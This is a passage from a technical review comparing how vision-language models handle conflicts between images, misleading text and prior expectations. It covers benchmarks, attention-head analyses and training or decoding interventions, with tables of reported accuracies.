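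In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built ViSiP-Bench, a test with 4,500 images of scenes that are rare but do occur, such as a square watermelon, rather than impossible animals. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most leading models answered 114. The team used photographs from the web where it could find them and generated the rest, some in the style of anime or oil paintings, so the objection still partly applies.

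Models also differ in what they expect. Ma and colleagues compared six models and found that they agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. They therefore put each question to a model without the image first and discarded the questions it answered correctly. On the remaining questions, they added the image and measured accuracy and the prior adherence rate:

prior adherence rate = questions on which the model keeps its no-image answer / questions on which its no-image answer was wrong

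This is a following rate measured against the model's own expectation instead of the test designer's. It still includes some cases where the model misread the image or guessed the same option twice by chance.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 24 models, with an accuracy of 69.9% and an adherence rate of 26.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% and 28.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% and 30.4%. The next table compares the smallest and largest versions in each open family, in per cent:

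| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | Prior adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2 to 38 billion | 42.9 → 63.0 | 51.5 → 30.0 |
| InternVL3 | 2 to 78 billion | 30.7 → 61.3 | 62.8 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 to 72 billion | 28.8 → 54.9 | 63.2 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 to 8 billion | 33.9 → 51.3 | 59.4 → 42.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 to 27 billion | 34.2 → 54.9 | 55.6 → 39.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 to 72 billion | 21.5 → 32.0 | 72.1 → 59.5 |

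Ma and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that prior adherence does not improve with scale. In all six model families, accuracy rises with every increase in size. Overall adherence falls each time except between the two largest InternVL3 models, where it is practically unchanged. Larger models may still adhere more strongly in some categories, as Ma and colleagues report.

Their experiments also show that accuracy on images that contradict expectations can rise while general benchmark scores fall sharply or barely change. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B in several ways to rely less on expectation. One method, which penalises answers that the model would give without the image, raised accuracy on ViSiP-Bench from 51.3% to 61.9%, but lowered the model's scores on MMMU-Pro from 55.9% to 41.9% and on MMStar from 70.9% to 56.2%. The team's own method, which teaches the model facts about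 rare situations, raised accuracy on ViSiP-Bench to 59.0% and changed the two general scores by less than two points.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. Prompting the same model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on ViSiP-Bench from 51.3% to 43.1%. But in *CounterCount*, turning on reasoning mode in four other models raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. A general benchmark score obtained with reasoning may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on image-text conflicts without reasoning, and vice versa.

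### Expectations and false statements in one test

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of expectations and false text, separately and together. The benchmark has 4,026 questions, built from about 800 images, at three levels of conflict. At level 1, an unusual image (say, a blue banana) comes with a neutral question. At level 2, the prompt makes a false statement about an ordinary image (say, it calls a yellow banana blue). At level 3, the image is unusual and the prompt states what one would normally expect (say, it calls a blue banana yellow).

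Half of the questions are multiple choice and half are open-ended. Here are the accuracies of the 12 models on the first two levels, in per cent:

| Model | Level 1, multiple choice | Level 2, multiple choice | Level 1, open-ended | Level 2, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 45.7 |
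| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.1 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 40.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77.8 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 75.8 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 44.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 66.9 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 65.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 57.6 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

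Whether performance on one kind of conflict predicts performance on the other depends on the question format. The rankings for unusual images and for false statements have a correlation of 0.79 in multiple choice and −0.09 in the open-ended format, where the 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues do not report these correlations, which were calculated from their published accuracies.

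The two formats rank the models almost identically on unusual images, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for false statements is −0.04. Under Campbell and Fiske's method, this pattern suggests that resistance to expectation is a stable property of these models, while the two level 2 scores measure different things. One possible reason is that the open-ended questions ask for an explanation of the scene that assumes the false premise, so a model may accept the premise just to comply with the request.

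The rankings differ mainly in where they place groups of models. The five Qwen models and GLM-4.6V do well on unusual images but take the bottom six places on open-ended questions with false statements. The two open-ended rankings have a correlation of 0.94 among the other six models and about 0.76 among the Qwen and GLM models. Deng and colleagues' results on photographs also showed agreement within each of two groups and almost none overall. This grouping comes from looking at the results, so it needs checking on new models, but it suggests that a score is a safer guide for comparing models within a family than models from different developers.

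Level 3 was meant to be the hardest, but average multiple-choice accuracy was only slightly lower there (70.2%) than at level 1 (74.4%) or level 2 (73.3%). Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.4% at level 3, higher than at either other level. No level combines an ordinary image with a neutral question, so the results give conflict accuracy but not the conflict drop.

Wang and colleagues also combine accuracy and the following rate into a visual robustness score:

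visual robustness score = 2 × accuracy × (1 − following rate) / (accuracy + 1 − following rate)

A model that is right 40% of the time and follows the misleading cue the other 60% scores 0.40. If it were equally accurate but none of its errors were related to the cue, it would score 0.57. The score therefore depends on the type of error as well as on accuracy, which is useful for diagnosis but less useful for someone who needs correct answers.

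### Which cue a model follows

*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in which the image, the text and prior expectation each support a different answer. In one example, the image shows a drone with eight propellers, the text mentions six, and a typical drone has four. The answer options are 4, 6 and 8, so the model's choice indicates which source it followed.

Before counting a result, Lu and colleagues check that the model gives the right answer when all three sources agree, and that it gives the usual answer when it has no image. Each of the 11 open models passed both checks on at least 93% of the samples. These are some of the results on the conflict questions, in per cent:

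| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text | Followed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

Larger Qwen3-VL models follow the text much less often than smaller ones. They also rely less on expectation, but that decline is slower and less steady. Expectation accounts for about half of the smallest model's errors and 82% of the largest model's. It was the more common cause of error in all 11 models.

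The benchmark has only 300 samples, each with two conflict questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of two to three points. The fall in text-following from 39.6% to 14.7% is much larger than this error, but the rise in reliance on expectation between the two smallest Qwen3-VL models, from 42.5% to 47.7%, could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the set is too small to support conclusions about particular kinds of knowledge.

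The design may exaggerate models' reliance on expectation because the usual answer is always option A, both in the conflict questions and in the two preliminary checks. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and then appear to rely entirely on expectation. *ChEF* found that some models favour particular letters. There are also only three options, so a model that misreads the image must choose one of the two misleading answers. The main finding would be more secure if the usual answer changed position.

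### What this means for prediction

If these results are right, a general score that rises with model size should predict resistance to false text better than resistance to expectation. Still, across the 11 models in *VTK-Bench*, those that follow text more often also tend to follow expectation more often (rank correlation 0.71, 95% interval about 0.1 to 0.9).

General scores might also predict performance less well on this kind of conflict than on false captions. Knowledge raises MMMU scores, but it can also strengthen a model's expectations about how many legs, stripes or propellers there should be. False captions do not have this direct link with what a model has learned. But better perception also raises general scores and should help with both kinds of conflict, so the net effect could go either way.

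Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which appear in three of these studies, show how much the answer varies. The larger model is also the stronger one on general benchmarks. The table gives conflict accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Source of conflict | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, counting | Mainly expectation | 16.6 | 13.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, level 1, multiple choice | Expectation | 79.1 | 80.5 |
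| Ma and colleagues | Expectation | 34.5 | 54.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, level 2, multiple choice | False statement | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, level 2, open-ended | False statement | 40.4 | 56.0 |

The larger model does clearly better with false statements in both formats. When images contradict expectations, it ranges from about 3 points worse than the smaller model to 20 points better. Counting an extra stripe and recognising a square watermelon both require a model to set aside what is usual, but they evidently also require different visual skills.

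Tests with unexpected images can also rank models from different families in opposite orders. InternVL3-78B scores six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on Ma and colleagues' rare scenes but nearly 14 points lower on Wang and colleagues' unusual images. Whichever model has the higher general score therefore does worse on one of these tests.

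## Experiments that change the model

Comparing a single model before and after a change avoids most of the differences in size, age and training data that complicate correlations across models. If general and conflict scores depend on the same ability, a change that raises or lowers one should do the same to the other.

### How a model decides between image and expectation

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) examined the internal workings of 11 open models when an image contradicted the expected answer. One picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where the expected answer is "parrot". For each picture, they measured the margin, which is the model's logit for the first token of the image's answer minus its logit for the first token of the expected answer. Logits are the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. A margin of 1 makes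 "eagle" about 2.7 times as likely as "parrot".

They counted an item as a conflict only if the model preferred the expected answer when it had no image. Once the model saw the image, the image's answer won 64% to 82% of these conflicts, depending on the model. Two things affected the outcome, the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × prior strength + c

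Clarity is 1 for an untouched image and falls as blur or noise increases. Prior strength is the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model isn't shown the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. If the answer has a 73% chance of following the image, blur that cuts clarity to a tenth lowers that chance to about 57%. Adding one unit of prior strength instead lowers it from 73% to about 68%. Both effects were clear in ten of the 11 models, but together they explained only 3–10% of the variation between items, so the formula can't predict individual answers.

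The object that contradicts the expectation matters most in the image. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.6 to 1.9, while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13. On heavily blurred images, restoring only that object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points.

To trace this evidence, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on the original picture and replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a greyscale copy. In the early layers, this lowered the margin only at the image tokens. In the late layers, it lowered the margin mainly at the position where the answer begins. The evidence therefore moves from the image tokens to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

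They then identified 20 attention heads that carry much of this evidence into the answer. A head is one of many small units in each layer that determine how much one token draws on others. Disabling the 20 heads reversed between 2% and 25% of the answers that had followed the image over the text, compared with at most 6.5% for randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The models use the same pathway when image and expectation agree as when they conflict. Visual evidence reaches the answer at about the same depth in both cases, and disabling the same attention heads lowers the margin by a similar amount. General benchmarks and conflict tests therefore rely on the same visual mechanism, so damaging it should lower both scores and improving it should raise both.

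However, the image can still lose when the route works. Tripling the selected heads' deviation from their average output made the image win 12–33% of the cases in which expectation had won. Since the image already wins about three-quarters of conflicts, this would raise its overall win rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points, minus any wins lost because of the change. On a second set of images, the selected heads did better than random ones in only five of nine models.

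Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that removing the image's influence is easier than restoring it. The results for the heads don't show this by themselves, because amplifying the heads reversed at least as large a share of the image's losses as disabling them did of its wins. Other results support it better. In three LLaVA models, removing part of the information at the image tokens reversed 34–42% of the image's wins, whereas sharpening the object or raising its contrast didn't increase the image's win rate in any of nine models.

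The additive formula also suggests why the two kinds of score can diverge. Suppose the image contributes 1 unit of evidence for its answer and expectation contributes 2 units for the usual answer. The margin is then 1 + 2 = 3 on an ordinary picture and 1 − 2 = −1 on a conflicting one, so the model gets the conflicting one wrong. Raising the image's contribution to 3 increases the margins to 5 and 1, respectively. Removing the expectation instead makes both margins 1, which corrects the answer on the conflicting picture but shrinks the margin on the ordinary one.

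Vankadaru and DuTell produced this second pattern in an experiment on NaturalBench, where each yes-or-no question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers. The answer a model gives without an image is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. The researchers adjusted LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal values along a direction associated with its no-image answer. Accuracy rose by 13.6 points on the photographs that contradicted this answer and fell by 11.8 points on those that agreed with it. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

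### Seeing the evidence and answering otherwise

Similar experiments with false text show more directly that a model can have the right evidence and not use it. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 questions about photographs. It answered 85.4% correctly from the image alone, but 47.3% when a passage of text supported a different answer. With heavily blurred photographs, it answered 65.1% correctly from the image alone, but 3.2% with the false text.

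Some attention heads shift the answer towards the image when given the values from an image-only run, and towards the text when given those from a text-only run. Ten examples were enough to select 30 such heads from the model's more than 1,000. Making these heads attend more to the image and less to the text raised accuracy under conflict from 47.3% to 79.5%, while changing 30 random heads had almost no effect. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to how the model chose between image and text. In three other models, steering heads this way recovered a smaller share of the loss.

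But steering only sets which source the model prefers. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the image's answer 1.3% of the time when Pan and colleagues steered it towards the text, and the text's answer 5.3% of the time, down from 42.2%, when they steered it towards the image. The model steered towards the image would therefore nearly always be wrong if the text were right. If the user knows that the image is reliable, deleting the text works even better than steering, with 85.4% accuracy. Pan and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which steers more strongly when the image and text give different answers and keeps most of the benefit of true text.

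*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) studied a related failure by replacing images with black rectangles. Hong and Quan checked whether a statement such as "The image is completely black" became more likely, whether the probabilities of the answer changed, and whether the model still gave an answer. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each. In 28.1% of cases, the model passed the first two checks but still made up an answer, which they call visual sycophancy. In 47.8%, it declined to answer or pointed out the problem. An earlier version of the paper put the visual sycophancy rate at 75.9%, but it had counted many refusals as made-up answers.

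Visual sycophancy is weaker evidence of a faulty choice than the steering results are. It shows that a model detects that the image is missing, but a conflict test requires the model to detect what the image shows. A model may also reasonably answer some questions from general knowledge.

Across the nine models, accuracy on ordinary images had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the rate of visual sycophancy (95% interval about −0.9 to 0.1). Hong and Quan also swapped in unrelated images and recorded how often models reported objects that the question mentioned but the image lacked. Models with higher ordinary accuracy made this error less often, with a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and resistance, calculated from the published rates.

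Changes within model families are less regular, and small gains in ordinary accuracy can accompany opposite changes in how often a model makes up answers about black images. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose by 3 points and the share of black images for which the model made up an answer fell from 45.8% to 4.7%. From the 11-billion to the 90-billion version of Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy rose by 1 point and that share rose from 45.8% to 76.4%.

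### Training on contradictions

The most direct way to raise a conflict score is to train on conflict items. Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned two old open models on about 15,000 examples built like those in the CLASH test, where the correct response to a contradiction is to report it. During training, they paired each image with its true or altered caption with equal probability, so that the models wouldn't learn to report a conflict every time.

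After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B detected 76.9% of the contradictions, up from none. Its accuracy with true captions barely changed, from 92.8% to 91.2%, so it had learned to tell true captions from false ones. On these figures, training improves overall accuracy if more than about 2% of captions are false. Training on all 30,000 generated examples, including those that failed the quality checks, raised detection only to 51.8%.

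The same training lowered LLaVA's scores on general questions, from 60.8% to 43.9% on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, which tests visual reasoning. Results on POPE, the yes-or-no test for absent objects, were mixed. Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing conflict examples with other training data to build a general-purpose model, though they didn't test whether this prevents the lower scores.

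The second model, mPLUG-Owl-1, improved on every test. Its detection rate rose from 6.6% to 57.5%, and it gained 9 points on OKVQA and 7 on GQA. But before training, 61.6% of its answers to the CLASH questions were unusable, compared with 7.1% afterward. It had also scored only 32–35% on POPE, where random guessing would give about 50%. Much of its improvement on both kinds of test probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

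Hong and Quan tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop making up answers, and both attempts failed. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. In the first attempt, the preferred answer came from the real image and the rejected one from a black image. Ordinary accuracy fell by only one point, but the model made up an answer for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%.

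Hong and Quan attribute this to the model memorising the preferred text, but their labelling error suggests another cause. They chose the training examples with the faulty rule from the earlier version. In the test questions, about two-thirds of the cases this rule selected for the model were refusals. If the training questions had a similar mix, most of the rejected answers were sensible refusals, and the training discouraged them.

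The second attempt rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on complex reasoning questions rose by 24 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 72.1% to 61.4%, and the share of unrelated images in which the model claimed to see absent objects rose from 15.1% to 49.2%.

### Methods that reduce hallucination

Other methods change how a trained model produces an answer without retraining it. Some compare its word probabilities for the real image with those for a distorted one, while others adjust its attention or internal values. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, reassessed six such methods on three 7-billion-parameter models. They measured how often the models' descriptions mentioned an object absent from the image, how many of the objects in the image the descriptions included, and how accurately the models answered MMStar questions,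 which require the image.

The average MMStar score fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and model. The changes ranged from −3.7 to +1.8 points, with a mean of −0.6. Many are small enough to be chance, since a score on MMStar's 1,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The unmodified models scored only 32–34%, and guessing would give 25%, so they had little visual reasoning ability to lose.

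Eight of the 18 combinations also failed at their main purpose, which was to reduce the share of descriptions with an invented object. Of the ten that succeeded, nine mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. For example, a method called CEI reduced LLaVA-1.5's share of descriptions with invented objects from 46.6% to 31.0%, but the model then mentioned only 68.6% of the real objects, down from 79.6%. Fazli and colleagues call this risk suppression, because the model makes fewer mistakes by mentioning fewer objects.

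Across the 18 combinations, the change in hallucination rate has a correlation of only 0.17 with the change in MMStar accuracy, so knowing how a method affected one score would have been almost no help in predicting its effect on the other. The positive sign means that less hallucination went with slightly lower accuracy. However, these are tests of free description and contain no misleading text.

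A training method did better on both. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measured how much each training example benefits from its image:

visual information gain = loss without the image − loss with the image

Lee and Hwang measured how much an image helps a model by comparing the model's loss with the original image and with a version blurred to remove the visual information. The loss is high when the model finds the correct answer unlikely. They also made this comparison for single tokens. On LLaVA's training data, the image reduced the loss for "white" by 3.59 and for "a" by 0.03. Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of image examples where the image reduced the loss most and, within those, trained only on the tokens that benefited most from the image.

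All four models they trained this way scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher on MMBench, and their rate of hallucinated answers on the MMHal test fell by 1.7 to 8.5 points. When they repeated Deng and colleagues' test with false descriptions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the training raised the model's accuracy with false text and left its clean accuracy about the same. This would be expected if training strengthens the contribution of the image.

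The MMBench gains are small and may be unstable. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on a random 70% of the examples lowered its MMBench score from 65.5% to 56.0%, and training it on the best 70% without selecting tokens gave only 57.6%. The improvement therefore depends entirely on the choice of tokens. Small differences in set-up matter for other methods too. Visual contrastive decoding reduced the number of objects LLaVA-1.5-7B invented in Lee and Hwang's tests but increased it in Fazli and colleagues' tests.

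### Paired changes in the two scores

The table gives the changes in percentage points, and a plus sign always means an improvement. It includes two results from Ma and colleagues' experiments with rare scenes. The first column of changes also covers hallucination and black images, which are not strictly conflict tests.

| Intervention and model | Conflict or related measure | Change | General measure | Change |
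|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on CLASH, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Contradictions detected | +76.9 | GQA | −14.4 |
| Fine-tuning on CLASH, mPLUG-Owl-1 | Contradictions detected | +50.9 | GQA | +7.0 |
| Training on visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers without hallucination | +8.5 | MMBench | +0.9 |
| CEI, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions without invented objects | +15.6 | MMStar | −1.4 |
| Internal adjustment, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Photographs that contradict the no-image answer | +13.6 | Photographs that agree with it | −11.8 |
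| Penalty for no-image answers, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rare scenes | +10.6 | MMMU-Pro | −14.0 |
| Training on unusual facts, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rare scenes | +7.7 | MMMU-Pro | Less than 2 either way |
| Preference training, real over black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Black images without a made-up answer | −53.9 | Ordinary questions | −1.0 |
| Preference training, step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unrelated images without a false claim | −34.1 | Ordinary questions | −10.7 |

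Several interventions raised one score and lowered the other, so the two scores don't measure a single ability. The changes also differed in size. The first preference training changed ordinary accuracy by one point and behaviour on black images by 54. These interventions are a selection, so counting how many moved both scores in the same direction would not show how often the scores move together in normal development, where a company adds many kinds of data at once.

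A model can also get a higher conflict score through a simple change in how it responds, such as reporting a contradiction every time. The fine-tuned LLaVA's accuracy with true captions rules this out within CLASH, but the model scored lower on GQA and OKVQA after fine-tuning, so it did not improve overall.

A model that always follows the image is harder to detect, because most conflict tests count the image's answer as correct. On those tests, steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards the image would look like a large gain in robustness. A test like Catapang's, which includes items where the text is right, would reveal the bias.

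A model can also raise some of these scores by declining to answer or saying less. CEI's gain on free descriptions comes partly from such caution, judging by how much the model still reports. The evidence for a real gain is strongest for training on visual tokens, since MMBench scores also improved and the model resisted false descriptions without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

### From small open models to frontier models

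Almost all of these interventions used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, several of them years old, which limits what the results imply for the best models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 86.8% and 88.5% of CLASH's contradictions without special training, so they could not repeat LLaVA's 77-point gain. They might still lose general ability if trained narrowly on conflicts, but developers normally mix such data with a lot of other data.

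Made-up answers fell from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, so newer training can also remove a weakness that looks typical of open models. But the newer models don't lead on every kind of conflict. In CLASH's multiple-choice test, Qwen3-VL-8B and its 30-billion-parameter version detected only 7.1% and 3.8% of the contradictions, mostly because they answered from the image and didn't mention the caption.

The evidence from frontier models is limited to their behaviour, since outside researchers cannot disable heads in a closed model. When Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all three relied less on the image when it was degraded. The models gave the image's answer in 83–91% of cases when the image was cropped to the contradicting object, and in 30–51% when it was cropped to a random area of the same size. The closed models seem to depend on the same evidence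 as the open models.

Other models may not process conflicting image and text in the same way. Even among the open models, disabling the selected attention heads reversed 25% of the cases in which Emu3-Chat had followed the image, but only 2% of those in Gemma-3-12B, so an intervention that works on one design may do little on another. The finding most likely to carry over is that detecting evidence and relying on it for the answer are separate steps. How often the second step fails has to be measured on each new model.
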